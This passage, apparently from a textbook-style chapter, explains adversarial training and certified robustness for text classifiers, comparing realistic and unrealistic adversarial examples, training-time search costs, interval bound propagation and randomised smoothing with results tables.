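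Eykholt and colleagues trained their domain-name classifier in three ways. One version trained on feature vectors from PGD, and another on real strings from URET's beam search with the learned policy:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary names | Accuracy on adversarial names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 19% |
| With adversarial feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
| With adversarial strings | 92% | 45% |

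Their explanation is that many of PGD's vectors belong to no real name, so the model lost accuracy on ordinary names by learning to resist inputs it would never receive. Even the best version got 55% of the adversarial names wrong. The policy had learned to attack the original classifier, so it may have missed weaknesses that appeared as the new one trained.

Unrealistic examples are not always useless. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared both kinds of training in three domains. This table shows accuracy under realistic attacks, using one of the paper's three datasets for each of the first two tasks:

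| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples were PGD vectors, none of which satisfied the rules that relate traffic features to each other. Training on them worked because PGD and the realistic attack mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. For malware, PGD's changes pointed in a very different direction from those made by an attack that edits real files, and making four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help.

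Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction and size. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the tweets, the unrealistic attack, which makes typos, and the realistic one, which replaces words with synonyms, moved in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts, yet the typo examples gave only about a quarter of the benefit. The paper's other explanation fits better, which is that the typo examples clustered in a few places, while the synonym examples covered more of the region near the boundary.

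Realistic examples can take a long time to produce. A PGD vector for malware took 0.002 seconds, while a working file took 45 seconds because the program had to run each candidate in an isolated machine to check that it still functioned. Producing the 1,500 files used for training one after another would take about 19 hours. The search's edges, which are the transformations it can apply, also limit what such training covers. The file attack never added a new DLL, a library that a Windows program loads, so the 95.2% result does not show robustness against attackers who do.

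### Searching before or during training

Training on examples prepared beforehand takes less computation, but those examples exploit the weaknesses of an earlier model. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on 7,382 examples from TextFooler, and separately on 825 from the stricter attack, and found no significant gain in robustness from either.

Ivgi and Berant compared preparing examples with searching at every training step, where half of each batch was adversarial to the current model. The table gives robust accuracy under two attacks and the training time as a multiple of ordinary training:

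| Training | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2%, 1× | 50.0%, 1× |
| Small shifts to word vectors during training (FreeLB) | 62.5%, 1.8× | 55.8%, 3.9× |
| Eight random versions per text, prepared beforehand | 60.9%, 8× | 61.3%, 9× |
| Best-first search beforehand | 54.3%, 60× | 62.3%, 63× |
| TextFooler during training | 67.4%, 58× | 65.3%, 28× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions during training | 68.5%, 249× | 66.0%, 280× |
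| Best-first search during training | 78.9%, 271× | 68.7%, 216× |

Searching during training gave the best results but multiplied training time by 271, which turns a one-hour run into 11 days. On IMDB, training on eight random versions of each text worked better than training on examples prepared by search, and took about an eighth of the time. Each example found by search was still more useful than a random one, since training on a single random version per text reached only 50.3%. FreeLB, whose shifted vectors match no actual words, also beat prepared search on IMDB, but not on BoolQ.

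The model trained with best-first search was also more robust to the genetic attack, which it had not trained on. Under that attack, its accuracy on IMDB was 81.9%, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training.

For programs, *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* combines the two approaches. It applies the edits before training but leaves blanks for names and text, which it fills during training using gradients. Training on single edits also helped against sequences of five. On one Java dataset, five edits lowered the F1 score from 32.3 to 9.8 for an ordinary model, and from 37.8 to 29.7 for the model trained on single edits. A second type of model gained much less, perhaps because its input consists of paths through a program's syntax tree, and a single edit changes many of them.

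### Proofs without trying every edit

A certified method proves that no edit within a limit changes the label, without testing every edited input. For the toy detector, the proof takes one line. The most damaging edit, replacing a consonant with a vowel, lowers the score by 1.79, so the label can't change within $k$ edits if

$$f(x) - 1.79k > 0 .$$

The score of lfjx is 2.20, which proves that it withstands any single edit. A name made of 12 consonants scores 8.68 and withstands any four edits. Checking this by search could require trying more than 600 billion sequences.

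Neural networks rarely have such a simple bound. Morris and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues that uses interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each number in the model with a range that covers every permitted input, then calculates the range of possible outputs. After one edit to lfjx, the length is between 3 and 5 and the number of vowels is 0 or 1. The lowest score in those ranges is

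$$0.81 \times 3 - 1.79 \times 1 - 1.04 = -0.40 ,$$

so the method can't certify lfjx, although no single edit fools the detector. The calculation combines a deletion with an added vowel, which takes two edits. In a deep network, each layer can add more impossible combinations. Certified training therefore lowers the calculated worst-case loss directly, but Ivgi and Berant note that for transformers, the type of network behind BERT, the bounds become too loose to be practical.

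Randomised smoothing avoids calculating bounds inside the network. One version for edit distance deletes each character with probability $p$, classifies what is left, and takes a majority vote over many random copies. If two strings are $r$ edits apart, there is a chance of at least $p^r$ that the deletions remove every difference between them. The edits can therefore change a label's expected share of the vote by at most

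$$1 - p^r .$$

With $p = 0.9$, three edits can shift a label's vote share by at most 27.1 percentage points, so they cannot change the winning label if it has more than 77.1% of the vote. The network can be of any kind, but it has to classify texts with 90% of their characters missing. The proof covers the voting system, not the original model, and it holds only with high probability because the vote share is estimated from a sample.

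A certificate also doesn't account for whether an edit changes the correct answer. Three character edits turn "bad" into "good", so a sentiment classifier certified for three edits on "a bad film" must give "a good film" the same label.

Certificates and searches give bounds from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under search} .$$

Suppose a method certifies 40% of a test set, and a search leaves the model with 65% accuracy. The 25% difference consists of texts that the search couldn't break and the method couldn't certify. A stronger search could break some of them, or a tighter bound could certify them.
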